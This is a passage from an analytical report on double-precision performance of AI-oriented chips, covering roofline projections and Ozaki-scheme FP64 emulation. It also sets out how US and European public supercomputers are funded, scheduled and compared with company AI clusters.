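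| MI430X | 288 | 23.3 | 12.4 | 11.7 | memory |

The B300 would run this kernel more slowly than the older H100, despite having more than twice the memory bandwidth. The MI430X has nearly nine times Rubin's FP64 speed but would run the kernel only 6% faster, because memory bandwidth would limit both chips.

### Real kernels on AI-first chips

*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) applied the roofline model to a broader sample of 47 workloads from eleven applications and benchmarks, measured on AMD's MI350X and MI355X. The workloads included molecular dynamics, fluid flow and neutron transport, and contained 131 kernel runs. Most of the runs were memory-bound, which seems to support the idea that scientific chips have more FP64 capacity than they need.

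Kernels can become limited by arithmetic when memory bandwidth grows faster than FP64 throughput. Świrydowicz and colleagues used their measurements and the roofline model to project that this would happen to about 50 of the 131 kernels on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. They did not run the kernels on either chip.

A kernel can hit the arithmetic limit on a new chip and still run faster than before, so the counts of 50 and 100 overstate how many kernels would lose speed compared with the MI355X. For example, a kernel with two operations per byte could reach 16 teraflop/s on the MI355X, where memory is the limit, and 33 teraflop/s on Rubin, where arithmetic is the limit. Rubin would be slower than the MI355X only for kernels with more than about four operations per byte. The MI455X would be slower above about 0.6 operations per byte, so many more kernels could lose speed on it. A kernel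 that uses the full FP64 rate of the MI355X would run at about one-sixteenth of that speed on the MI455X.

Świrydowicz and colleagues all work for AMD, which is selling the MI430X as its chip for science, and they recommend continued investment in such chips. However, their results are even less favourable to AMD's MI455X than to Rubin.

### The Ozaki scheme

Chips with slow FP64 units can emulate double precision instead. Ozaki and colleagues introduced one method, the Ozaki scheme, in 2012. It replaces one high-precision matrix multiplication with many low-precision ones, each computed without rounding error. The same idea works with decimal numbers. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to work out 4,321 × 8,765.

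1. Split each number into short slices. 4,321 becomes 43 hundreds and 21, while 8,765 becomes 87 hundreds and 65.
2. Multiply every slice of one number by every slice of the other. The products are 43 × 87 = 3,741, 43 × 65 = 2,795, 21 × 87 = 1,827 and 21 × 65 = 1,365.
3. Recombine the products with the right number of zeros: 37,410,000 + 279,500 + 182,700 + 1,365 = 37,873,565, which is exactly right.

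For matrices, the program first scales each row or column by a power of two, then splits every entry into slices to form several matrices of short numbers. These numbers are short enough that the fast matrix units can multiply them and add up the products without rounding. The program then scales the partial results back and adds them in FP64. Mukunoki shows that integer arithmetic can replace even these last FP64 operations, so the method could work on a chip with no FP64 hardware.

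The extra work in emulating FP64 comes mainly from the multiplications, whose number grows with the square of the number of slices. Mukunoki calculates that with FP8 inputs, full FP64 accuracy takes 11 slices per matrix, and therefore 121 multiplications, for most matrix sizes. FP16 holds more digits and needs 64 multiplications for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. 8-bit integers need only seven or eight slices, because none of their bits go to an exponent.

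A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, a machine could divide each number by 7, 8 and 9, which leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 8 for 17 and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. It then multiplies the two remainders for each divisor and takes the remainder of the result by that same divisor, which gives 6, 7 and 4. Because no two of 7, 8 and 9 share a factor greater than 1 and their product is 504, only one number from 0 to 503 leaves those remainders. It is 391, the correct product.

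With 8-bit integers, Ozaki II needs one matrix multiplication per divisor, and about 15 or 16 divisors are enough for FP64 accuracy. The slice method typically needs more, up to 49 multiplications with seven slices or 64 with eight, although a program can skip those that would not affect the result. An FP8 version of Ozaki II needs about three multiplications per divisor because FP8 holds fewer digits than an 8-bit integer.

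Nvidia added this kind of emulation to cuBLAS, its standard matrix library, in October 2025. The B300 is poorly suited to it because Nvidia removed the fast 8-bit integer units that work best for the method.

### Emulation in AMD's tests

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki II on three chips with GEMMul8, a program from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The table shows measured speeds in teraflop/s for square matrices, using 16 divisors for 8-bit integers and 12 for FP8.

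| Rows in matrix | MI355X, native | MI355X, integers | B200, native | B200, integers | B300, native | B300, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 16,384 | 69 | 124 | 36 | 131 | 1.1 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

Emulation works well for large matrices. At 32,768 rows, a B300 using emulation is 67 times as fast as it is using its own FP64 units, twice as fast as a B200 using native arithmetic, and slightly faster than an MI355X using native arithmetic. The advantage shrinks or disappears for small matrices because, as in HPL, the arithmetic grows faster than the number of entries, so splitting and recombining take up a larger share of the time at small sizes. At 1,024 rows, emulation on the MI355X and B200 is several times slower than native arithmetic.

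Emulation also loses more speed than native arithmetic when matrix sizes are slightly misaligned, such as 4,097 rows instead of 4,096. On the MI355X, such sizes reduced native speed by less than 5% but could reduce emulated speed by more than 25%. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so one extra row creates partly empty blocks, and emulation repeats that waste in each of its 12 or 16 multiplications.

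Emulation also takes more memory. With 40,960 rows, the two inputs and the result take up 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation with 8-bit integers raises the total to as much as 3.1 times that. With 32,768 rows, the matrices take up 24 gigabytes and the FP8 method needs another 96, for a total of five times the native amount. The B300 and Rubin both process 8-bit integers slowly, so the FP8 figure is the relevant one for them, at least with this program. Programs that keep the intermediate numbers on the chip could avoid much of this extra memory use.

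Emulation did well in most of the accuracy tests. Świrydowicz and colleagues tried matrices with condition numbers (a measure of how strongly small errors can affect a result) from 1 to 10^17. With enough divisors, the emulated products stayed close to the native ones across that range. They were also identical on all three chips, whereas native FP64 answers differed slightly from chip to chip. This makes emulation more reproducible but not more accurate.

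Badly scaled matrices were the exception. The team multiplied each column of one matrix by a random power of two and divided the matching row of the other by the same number. These changes cancel in exact arithmetic, and native FP64 gave the same product as before. The emulated product became less accurate as the range of scales grew and was clearly wrong once the powers ran from about 2^-34 to 2^34.

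The failure occurs because the method splits all the numbers in a row using one shared scale factor, whereas each FP64 number has its own exponent. If a row contains both very large and very small entries, the shared scale leaves few digits for the small ones. The lost digits affect the result when the small entries are multiplied by very large ones in the other matrix.

A simulation could have this problem if it stored quantities in very different units side by side, such as pressures in pascals and tiny chemical concentrations. Rescaling the matrices beforehand would often help, and researchers have developed versions of the emulation that choose the required precision automatically. But a program has to detect the problem before applying either remedy, a check that native FP64 does not need.

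### How much of science is matrix multiplication?

Even perfect emulation helps only programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing is suitable. FP64 matrix multiplication is not dominant in ten of their eleven applications and benchmarks.

The estimate seems to rest on the remaining one in eleven, or 9%, which is weak evidence for all of scientific computing. The eleven programs are mostly small stand-ins for real applications, and two are pure tests of memory and sparse equations. The count also gives each program equal weight, however much machine time it uses. The sample has no quantum chemistry program, although Mukunoki notes that researchers have applied the Ozaki scheme in that field. A centre that runs mainly quantum chemistry or dense equation solvers could have a much higher share.

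The broader point is still convincing. Stencils, sums and sparse equations are common in simulation, and a faster matrix library doesn't speed them up unless someone rewrites the program.

### Matsuoka's case for FP8

Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre in Kobe, thinks such rewriting could cover most of the important cases. He argues that FP8 multiplications can together emulate an FP64 multiplication, which can perform the main calculations in standard kernels such as stencils and Fourier transforms. Solvers combine these kernels, and complete applications combine solvers, so if each kernel can run on FP8 units, most of the applications' arithmetic can too.

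The title is stronger than the claim. Matsuoka limits it to kernels in which matrix work dominates, and retains integer arithmetic, 32-bit sums and some native FP64 for other tasks. The claim also depends on several conditions:

- The intermediate numbers have to stay on the chip, so that emulation adds almost no memory traffic.
- The chip has to split and recombine numbers while its matrix units are busy with other work.
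- The entries in a row have to fall within a limited range. Rows that don't must go to the native FP64 units.

The speed limits in Matsuoka's model follow from simple arithmetic. With 12 divisors, FP8 emulation takes three multiplications for each and one more to find suitable scale factors, or 37 in all. Dividing each chip's FP8 peak by 37 gives:

B300: 5,000 ÷ 37 = 135 teraflop/s

Rubin: 17,500 ÷ 37 = 473 teraflop/s

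An earlier version of the paper gave 108 for Rubin because it used an outside estimate of the chip's FP8 speed that was far too low.

In AMD's tests the B300 reached 74 teraflop/s, or 55% of the 135 in the model. Świrydowicz and colleagues' own limit, a speed-up of 641 times on the B300, is much less realistic because they used the sparse FP8 rate and counted one multiplication per divisor instead of three. They measured a speed-up of 67 times, while Matsuoka's limit implies a maximum of about 104.

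### The exceptions that Matsuoka concedes

Earlier versions of Matsuoka's model also left out the overhead of splitting the inputs, as three Nvidia researchers pointed out in a review. The omission was serious because kernels that wait for memory typically read far more numbers than they write. Including this overhead produced most of the exceptions in the current version.

Multiplying large square matrices is an exception. The chip has to split the inputs repeatedly, which holds Rubin to about 235 teraflop/s, half the model's limit. That is fairly close to the 200 teraflop/s Nvidia advertises.

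Sparse matrix–vector multiplication is also an exception. Many simulations use it to solve equations in which most coefficients are zero. At present, splitting the numbers takes more time than emulation saves, so Matsuoka assigns this operation to the native FP64 units, along with ordinary matrix–vector products. A program that uses the same matrix many times could split it once and store the pieces, but it would then have to read more data for each multiplication.

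This concession matters less than it seems to. Each non-zero coefficient takes one multiplication and one addition, and the chip typically has to read an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position. That is about 0.17 operations per byte, almost exactly the B300's ridge point, so even its few FP64 units can nearly keep up with its memory on this kernel.

The three-dimensional Fourier transform, which turbulence and materials programs often use, is more of a problem. In Matsuoka's model, emulation on the B300 takes 63 to 87 milliseconds for a grid with 1,024 points on each side, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. Emulation would still be 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native double-precision units, but getting close to the memory limit would require changes to the chip, including restoring fast 8-bit integer arithmetic.

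Sums and dot products don't suit matrix units, so Matsuoka computes them in 32-bit arithmetic and corrects for rounding errors, but the accuracy guarantee is weaker.

The model predicts that the B300 would match or beat the H100 on every workload studied if all the model's conditions were met. With the conversion overhead of current software, the B300 would stay within 7% of the H100's scaling by sending some kernels to the native units. Matsuoka leaves the measurements to a later paper, so the tests on single matrix multiplications are the best available check on these predictions.

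| Result | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large emulated multiplication, B300 | 74 teraflop/s | measured |
| Upper limit, B300 | 135 teraflop/s | modelled |
| Upper limit, Rubin | 473 teraflop/s | modelled |
| Large square matrices, Rubin | about 235 teraflop/s | modelled |
| Emulated multiplication, Rubin | 200 teraflop/s | Nvidia's preliminary specification |
| Kernels limited by arithmetic on Rubin and MI455X | about 50 and 100 of 131 | modelled from measurements on older chips |
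| Fourier transform, B300 | 63–87 milliseconds | modelled |

### Could laboratories buy AI-first chips?

The answer depends on the chip. The next table uses the roofline model to compare three AI-first chips with El Capitan's MI300A on kernels that use only the ordinary FP64 units. It shows where each chip would become slower.

| Chip | Slower than the MI300A above | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
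| Rubin | 6.2 operations per byte | 1.9 times |
| MI455X | 0.9 operations per byte | 12 times |
| B300 | 0.25 operations per byte | 47 times |

A laboratory could probably replace its present chips with Rubin and lose little performance. Kernels limited by memory bandwidth would run up to four times as fast, because Rubin has four times the bandwidth. Large matrix multiplications would be faster if Nvidia's figure of 200 teraflop/s is accurate, since the MI300A's peak is 123. The only kernels to slow down would be those that do a lot of arithmetic on little data and cannot be rewritten as large matrix multiplications, and they would lose at most about half their speed.

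Rubin can do this mainly because it has 33 teraflop/s of ordinary FP64. For example, the Fourier transform on the 1,024-point grid takes about 161 billion operations by the usual count. Rubin's native units could do them in roughly 5 milliseconds, about as long as memory takes to deliver the data. This kernel, which causes Matsuoka the most trouble on the B300, may therefore need no emulation on Rubin.

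The B300 would be a poor general replacement. The stencil from the earlier example would run at half its MI300A speed, and the native Fourier transform would take over 120 milliseconds instead of about 20. A centre could use the B300 for AI, large matrix multiplications and sparse equations, but other programs would depend on FP8 kernels, most of which Matsuoka has only modelled.

The MI455X falls between the two. It would run the stencil almost twice as fast as the MI300A, but the Fourier transform would take about 32 milliseconds. Its FP8 units should be good at emulating double precision, with a limit of about 540 teraflop/s by Matsuoka's formula, but emulation helps only with matrix work.

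These comparisons are per chip, so they ignore price and power. They also assume that programs reach the limits of the roofline model, which real programs rarely do. Still, they suggest that laboratories need some native FP64, but much less than the MI430X provides. AMD advertises the MI430X as 8.7 times as fast as Rubin in FP64, but a program gets that full advantage only if it does more than about 12 operations per byte. About 80 of the 131 kernels in AMD's own study would still be limited by memory bandwidth on Rubin, and for those the MI430X's advantage is at most about 6%.

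## Budgets, schedules and missions: how public machines are bought, and what is on order

Public machines have fewer chips than the largest company clusters mainly because laboratories have much less money and electrical power for them. Their chips tend to be older because laboratories order machines years ahead and keep them for years. The US Department of Energy has begun to share the cost and use of some new machines with companies. The largest of these, Solstice at Argonne, would have about nine times El Capitan's AI throughput, but it has no opening date.

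### What the machines cost

In 2019 the Department of Energy announced contracts worth about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, and about $500 million for Aurora. By March 2025 Colossus had 200,000 chips, and its hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion.

| Machine | Price | Price per accelerator | Price per exaflop/s of AI throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | about $600 million | $15,000 | $40 million |
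| Aurora | about $500 million | $8,000 | $17 million |
| El Capitan | about $600 million | $13,500 | $14 million |
| Colossus, March 2025 | estimated $7 billion | $35,000 | $35 million |

El Capitan cost much less per chip than Colossus, which cost nearly twelve times as much in total but had only 4.5 times as many chips. At Colossus's price per chip, El Capitan's budget would have bought about 17,000 accelerators instead of more than 44,000. The difference in budgets is therefore more than enough to explain the difference in chip numbers.

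The prices are not strictly comparable. The laboratories' figures are contract values from 2019, when a dollar bought about a quarter more than in 2025, and they include some of the suppliers' development work. The figure for Colossus is an outside estimate of hardware cost. Adjusting for inflation raises El Capitan's price to about $17,000 per chip, still half of Colossus's. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Nvidia was selling H100s during a severe shortage, whereas El Capitan's suppliers had agreed on a price before the AI boom.

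Company spending has since grown much faster than public spending. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, or nearly 80 times as much as El Capitan. This fits Morgan's view that budgets have slowed supercomputing more than technology has.

The US government's main new programme in this area is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments to it. Spent entirely on data centres, that would pay for about 130 megawatts, a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. But the programme also funds research, starting with 278 projects, so the amount available for machines must be smaller.

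### From contract to full service

A laboratory usually waits several years between ordering an exascale machine and opening it to all its intended users.

| Machine | Order or plan announced | In service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | May 2019 | April 2023 | 4 years |
| Aurora | April 2015, as an exascale machine March 2019 | early 2025 | nearly 10 years, or 6 from the second date |
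| El Capitan | August 2019 | 2025 | between 5 and 6 years |
| JUPITER | October 2023 | inaugurated September 2025 | 2 years |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | June 2024 | September 2024 | 3 months |

Colossus took slightly longer to build than the table suggests, because xAI had started work before it announced the site. xAI says construction took 122 days. The company moved into an existing factory and bought chips that Nvidia was already making in large numbers.

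The three American laboratories ordered chips that did not exist yet. AMD launched Frontier's MI250X two and a half years after the contract, and El Capitan's MI300A more than four years after. Ordering early gives a laboratory some influence over the design and scientists time to adapt their programs. The chips can still be fairly new when the machine enters service, as El Capitan's were only about a year old. JUPITER's buyers chose a chip that Nvidia had already announced, and waited about two years.

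Aurora shows how an order can go wrong. The original order was for a machine with a peak of 180 petaflop/s, due in 2018, but Intel abandoned the processor planned for it. The department then changed the order to an exascale machine due in 2021. Delays to Intel's new GPU pushed back that date too. By the time general users got access, the GPU had been on the market for about two years, and it was slower at AI than the older H100.

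More time passes between installation and full use. IT Pro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* lists Frontier as coming online in 2021, Aurora in 2023 and El Capitan in 2024. Frontier and Aurora each took well over a year after that to open fully, while engineers fixed faults and selected teams tried out their programs. Nvidia had been shipping the H100 for about six months when Frontier reached full service.

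Laboratories then keep the same chips for years. Oak Ridge ran Summit from 2018 to 2024 and expects Frontier's successor in 2028, seven years after Frontier's installation. Companies also keep old chips in use. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, where most of the chips are of the older H100 generation. But companies buy so often that there is always a newer company site to compare with the laboratory's machine.

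### The requirements for power and double precision

The US exascale programme planned for machines that would need 20 to 30 megawatts, in large part because of the cost of electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that draws 30 megawatts all year costs $21 million, or more than $100 million over five years. Frontier (24.6 megawatts) and El Capitan (29.7) stayed within the target by their average power on HPL, while Aurora (38.7) exceeded it.

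A power limit like this keeps a machine small whatever chips it uses. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 exaflop/s of AI throughput per megawatt of capacity, so 30 megawatts of the same hardware would provide about 35 exaflop/s, less than El Capitan has. If the 30 megawatts were average consumption rather than capacity, the figure could reach 60 exaflop/s, which is still only 4% of Colossus 2's throughput.

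In 2018 Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore issued CORAL-2, a joint request for proposals that offered up to $1.8 billion for as many as three machines. The laboratories explicitly required a double-precision peak above one exaflop/s and asked for large speed-ups on a set of scientific programs. The request led to Frontier and El Capitan.

Such a requirement limits the choice of chip, but less than one might expect. A peak of one exaflop/s in FP64 takes about:

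- 16,000 of El Capitan's MI300As
- 25,000 of Nvidia's B200s
- 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubins
- 770,000 of Nvidia's B300s

A laboratory with this requirement could not sensibly buy B300s, but it could buy B200s, which are just as fast at 16 bits. The requirement also gives a laboratory no reason to add chips once its scientific programs run fast enough, whereas an AI company can usually use more.

### Nuclear weapons and open science

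The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Its weapons laboratories instead use simulations, together with old test data and non-nuclear experiments, to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. El Capitan's main purpose is to run these simulations. Livermore shares the machine with Los Alamos and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, and most of the work is classified. An outside group could not simply apply for time to train a language model.

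Weapons scientists need many runs as well as large ones. They repeat a simulation with slightly different assumptions about materials or manufacturing to learn how uncertain the result is. A machine can do many of these runs at once, so Livermore's usual practice of dividing it among medium-sized jobs suits the mission better than it would suit training one huge model.

Los Alamos will use its next machine, Mission, for similar work. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Mission will replace Crossroads, which performs predictive weapon calculations. In *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (Department of Energy, 2026), the laboratory's chief architect, Galen Shipman, emphasises memory bandwidth and support for complex applications. That fits AMD's finding that most of the scientific kernels it studied are limited by memory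 access, which makes peak speed in any format less important for such programs.

Frontier and Aurora serve open science, meaning unclassified research with published results. INCITE, a yearly competition, awards up to 60% of the time on these machines to researchers from universities, laboratories and companies. A second programme supports the department's own priorities, and the directors of the computing centres distribute the rest. AI training projects must compete with proposals in fields such as fusion, climate and new materials.

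As a rough illustration, suppose forty INCITE projects shared 60% of Frontier equally. Each would have 1.5% of the machine, or about 590 accelerators, all year. At 35% utilisation, each project could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, less than half the number used to train Apertus. Real awards vary in size. A project can also use its hours in short bursts on many more chips, but this doesn't increase its total.

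### Machines on order

The Department of Energy announced nine new machines in October 2025, a month before President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission. They range from small systems for running models to the much larger Solstice. Three of them, Minerva, Janus and Tara, are Argonne systems for inference and staff training, and their sizes are not public. The table covers the main purchases, along with others in the United States and Europe.

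| Machine | Owner or host | Main chips | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | AMD MI355X | planned for early 2026 | open since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwells | planned for first half of 2026 | installation under way in May 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Rubins | none set | in early development |
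| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | 2028 | on order |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | planned for 2026 | on order in June 2026 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 and 2028 | on order |
| Horizon | University of Texas | 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwells | November 2026 | open to early users |
| Alice Recoque | EuroHPC, hosted in France | AMD MI430X | not announced | on order since November 2025 |
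| LUMI-AI | EuroHPC, hosted in Finland | AMD MI430X | 2027 | on order |

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux is the first Genesis Mission machine to open. It opened 13 months after it was announced, a much shorter wait than for the exascale machines, although Oak Ridge had hoped to deploy it in early 2026. Lux ranked 14th on November's TOP500 list, according to Roach (2026) in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The twelfth-placed machine scored 342.6 petaflop/s, so Lux can't have scored more. At El Capitan's HPL efficiency, Lux would have at most about 6,800 chips and an AI throughput of up to 17 exaflop/s, only slightly more than Frontier's. It could be larger if the benchmark used only part of the machine.

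Horizon, funded by the National Science Foundation, is the new flagship supercomputer for American universities. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) gives it an HPL score of 132 petaflop/s and 20 exaflop/s of AI performance in 16-bit formats. The AI figure equals 5 petaflop/s per GPU, twice the dense rate of Nvidia's Blackwell, so it almost certainly counts sparsity. Horizon's dense AI throughput is about 10 exaflop/s, less than 1% of Colossus 2's. The university says its nearly 5,500 GPUs, including those in older machines, are the highest concentration of computing power at any US university.

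Other new machines are also behind their original schedules. Zhang (2025) reported that Los Alamos planned to have both Mission and Vision running in 2027. By July 2026, the Department of Energy expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reports that Los Alamos is getting a third machine, Veritas, and lists Blue Lion, a German machine due in 2027 that also uses Vera Rubin.

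AMD designed the MI430X for heavy double-precision work, and the chip is popular with public buyers. StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* calls Discovery the chip's flagship system. Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*, reports that Alice Recoque and the €387.8 million LUMI-AI will also use it. It is an odd choice for LUMI-AI because it probably has less than half the 16-bit speed of the related MI455X. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, names the French manufacturer Bull as LUMI-AI's main contractor.

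Nobody has announced how many chips Discovery will have. If it has as many as Frontier, it would reach about 90 exaflop/s at 16 bits, assuming the estimated 2.3 petaflop/s per MI430X. The same number of MI455Xs would reach nearly 200. In this case, designing for double precision may reduce a public machine's AI throughput, but even 200 exaflop/s would be about a seventh of what Colossus 2 already has, two years before Discovery is due.

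Buyers of Nvidia's Rubin face a milder trade-off because the chip combines high AI throughput with enough native FP64 for most kernels. For those who want more, Nvidia plans to release Rubin HPC in 2028, a version with nearly twice as many general-purpose cores, according to Deutscher's *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (2026).

### Sharing the cost and the chips with companies

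In an ordinary purchase, Congress provides the money, the laboratory chooses a supplier, and the government owns the finished machine. Los Alamos is buying Mission and Vision in roughly this way. Zhang quotes the laboratory as saying the project depends on "the availability of appropriations", so a budget dispute in Congress could delay it.

Lux, Equinox and Solstice depend on partnerships instead. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". For Solstice, NVIDIA (2025) refers to "industry investments and use cases". This means companies pay for part of the machine and use part of it.

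This arrangement gives the department computing power sooner. Oracle agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to Nvidia chips in Oracle's own cloud, before either Argonne machine existed. The partner presumably gains a customer, a site and help with permits. Argonne links the announcement to a presidential order on faster permits for data centres.

Few of the financial terms are public. Oak Ridge puts the combined public and private money for Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion, but does not say how much comes from AMD and the manufacturer HPE. Spokespeople for the laboratories declined to give Zhang further details. The partners also have not published how they will divide the computing time.

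Together with AMD, Arena Physica intends to use Lux to train a model that predicts electromagnetic fields for the design of chips and communications equipment. EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed a start date or how much of the machine it will use.

Shared use makes the peak of these machines a less reliable guide to public capacity. If Solstice's partners kept half of it, the public would have about 200 exaflop/s, 4.6 times as much as El Capitan. If they kept nine-tenths, the public would have slightly less than El Capitan provides. Both splits are hypothetical, but public capacity depends heavily on the actual terms, which are unpublished.

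Cost sharing may also affect which chips the laboratories get. A commercial partner will want hardware that it can use or rent out, which favours standard AI chips over ones designed for science. Lux uses the MI355X and Equinox uses Blackwell, both of which companies buy in large numbers. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, vice president Ian Buck presents this as an advantage because scientists will have the same chips and software as the major AI laboratories.

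### Solstice and its 5,000 exaflops

Nvidia and the Department of Energy first announced Solstice in October 2025 with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia gave a combined figure of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox. Across 110,000 GPUs in total, that is 20 petaflops per GPU, the B200's FP4 rate with sparsity.

The chip has since changed. Nvidia's account of an event in May 2026, where Buck appeared with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, describes Solstice as having 100,000 GPUs "with NVIDIA Vera Rubin". Buck put its speed at 5,000 exaflops:

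5,000 exaflop/s ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 50 petaflop/s per GPU

This is also a 4-bit rate. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflop/s per Rubin for running models in FP4 and 35 for training them. Davison's article supports this interpretation, since it gives more than 7 exaflops of AI performance for a 144-GPU system, or about 49 petaflop/s per GPU. The dense peaks for other formats are much lower.

| Peak of 100,000 GPUs (exaflop/s) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
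|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's "AI" figure | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| FP8, dense | 500 | 1,750 |
| 16-bit, dense | 250 | 400 |
| FP64, native | 4.0 | 3.3 |

At the 16-bit precision used to compare the other machines, Solstice would therefore have a throughput of 400 exaflop/s, one-twelfth of the advertised number. That is about twice the throughput of Colossus in March 2025 and 3.6 times that of Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER combined.

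Buck also said the 5,000 exaflops were five times larger than the TOP500 list combined. The comparison can't be based on HPL scores, which totaled less than 20 exaflop/s for all 500 machines in November 2026. Solstice's peak in native FP64 would be about a sixth of that total, but it would still exceed LineShine's peak of 2.74 exaflop/s. A machine that the department is buying for AI could therefore compete for first place on the TOP500.

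No official source gives a date for Solstice. Nvidia's 2025 announcement gave a target only for Equinox, which was due in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's account of the May 2026 event described Equinox as "being stood up now", but in July the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page still described both machines as in the early stages of development. Equinox therefore seems to have missed its target, and Solstice is unlikely to open soon because it needs ten times as many chips, from a later generation.

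### Solstice among the company sites

If Solstice opened today, it would rank sixth at best in 16-bit throughput, behind Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta but ahead of Colossus 1. In FP8 it could come third, just ahead of New Carlisle, because Nvidia increased Rubin's 8-bit speed far more than its 16-bit speed.

Solstice would have 27% of Colossus 2's 16-bit throughput, compared with El Capitan's 3%. It would have 17% as many chips as Colossus 2, but each would be 1.6 times as fast, so the gap would come entirely from the number of chips, as El Capitan's did in early 2025.

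These rankings will be out of date when Solstice actually opens. If the capacity of the largest AI site kept doubling about every seven months, Solstice's share of that site's FP8 throughput would be:

- 60% if it opened in December 2026
- 18% if it opened in December 2027
- 6% if it opened in December 2028

The trend may well slow, since continuing it would require enormous amounts of power by 2028. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be the largest that year. If that site had as much throughput per megawatt as OpenAI plans to get from Rubin chips at Shackelford, Solstice would have about 15% of Wisconsin's throughput. The likely range for 2028 is therefore wide, but Solstice is very unlikely to rank first.

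Switching from Blackwell to Rubin raises Solstice's FP8 throughput by a factor of 3.5, which the leading site gains in about 13 months on the same trend. At 16 bits the factor is only 1.6, which the leading site gains in about five months. A delay longer than either period would leave Solstice further behind the leading site at that precision than the original plan would have, although scientists would still get a faster machine.

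A shortage of power or money could cause such a delay. Epoch AI's projection for Shackelford implies about 3.4 kilowatts of IT power per Rubin GPU, so Solstice would need roughly 340 megawatts. That is more than ten times the exascale programme's power target and about the same as Colossus 1. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Solstice would cost about $13 billion, more than twice the federal commitments to the whole Genesis Mission. This estimate is crude, but even at a third of that price, Solstice would cost seven times as much as El Capitan. The department would almost certainly need its partners to pay for most of it, and they would presumably expect a large share of the computing time in return.
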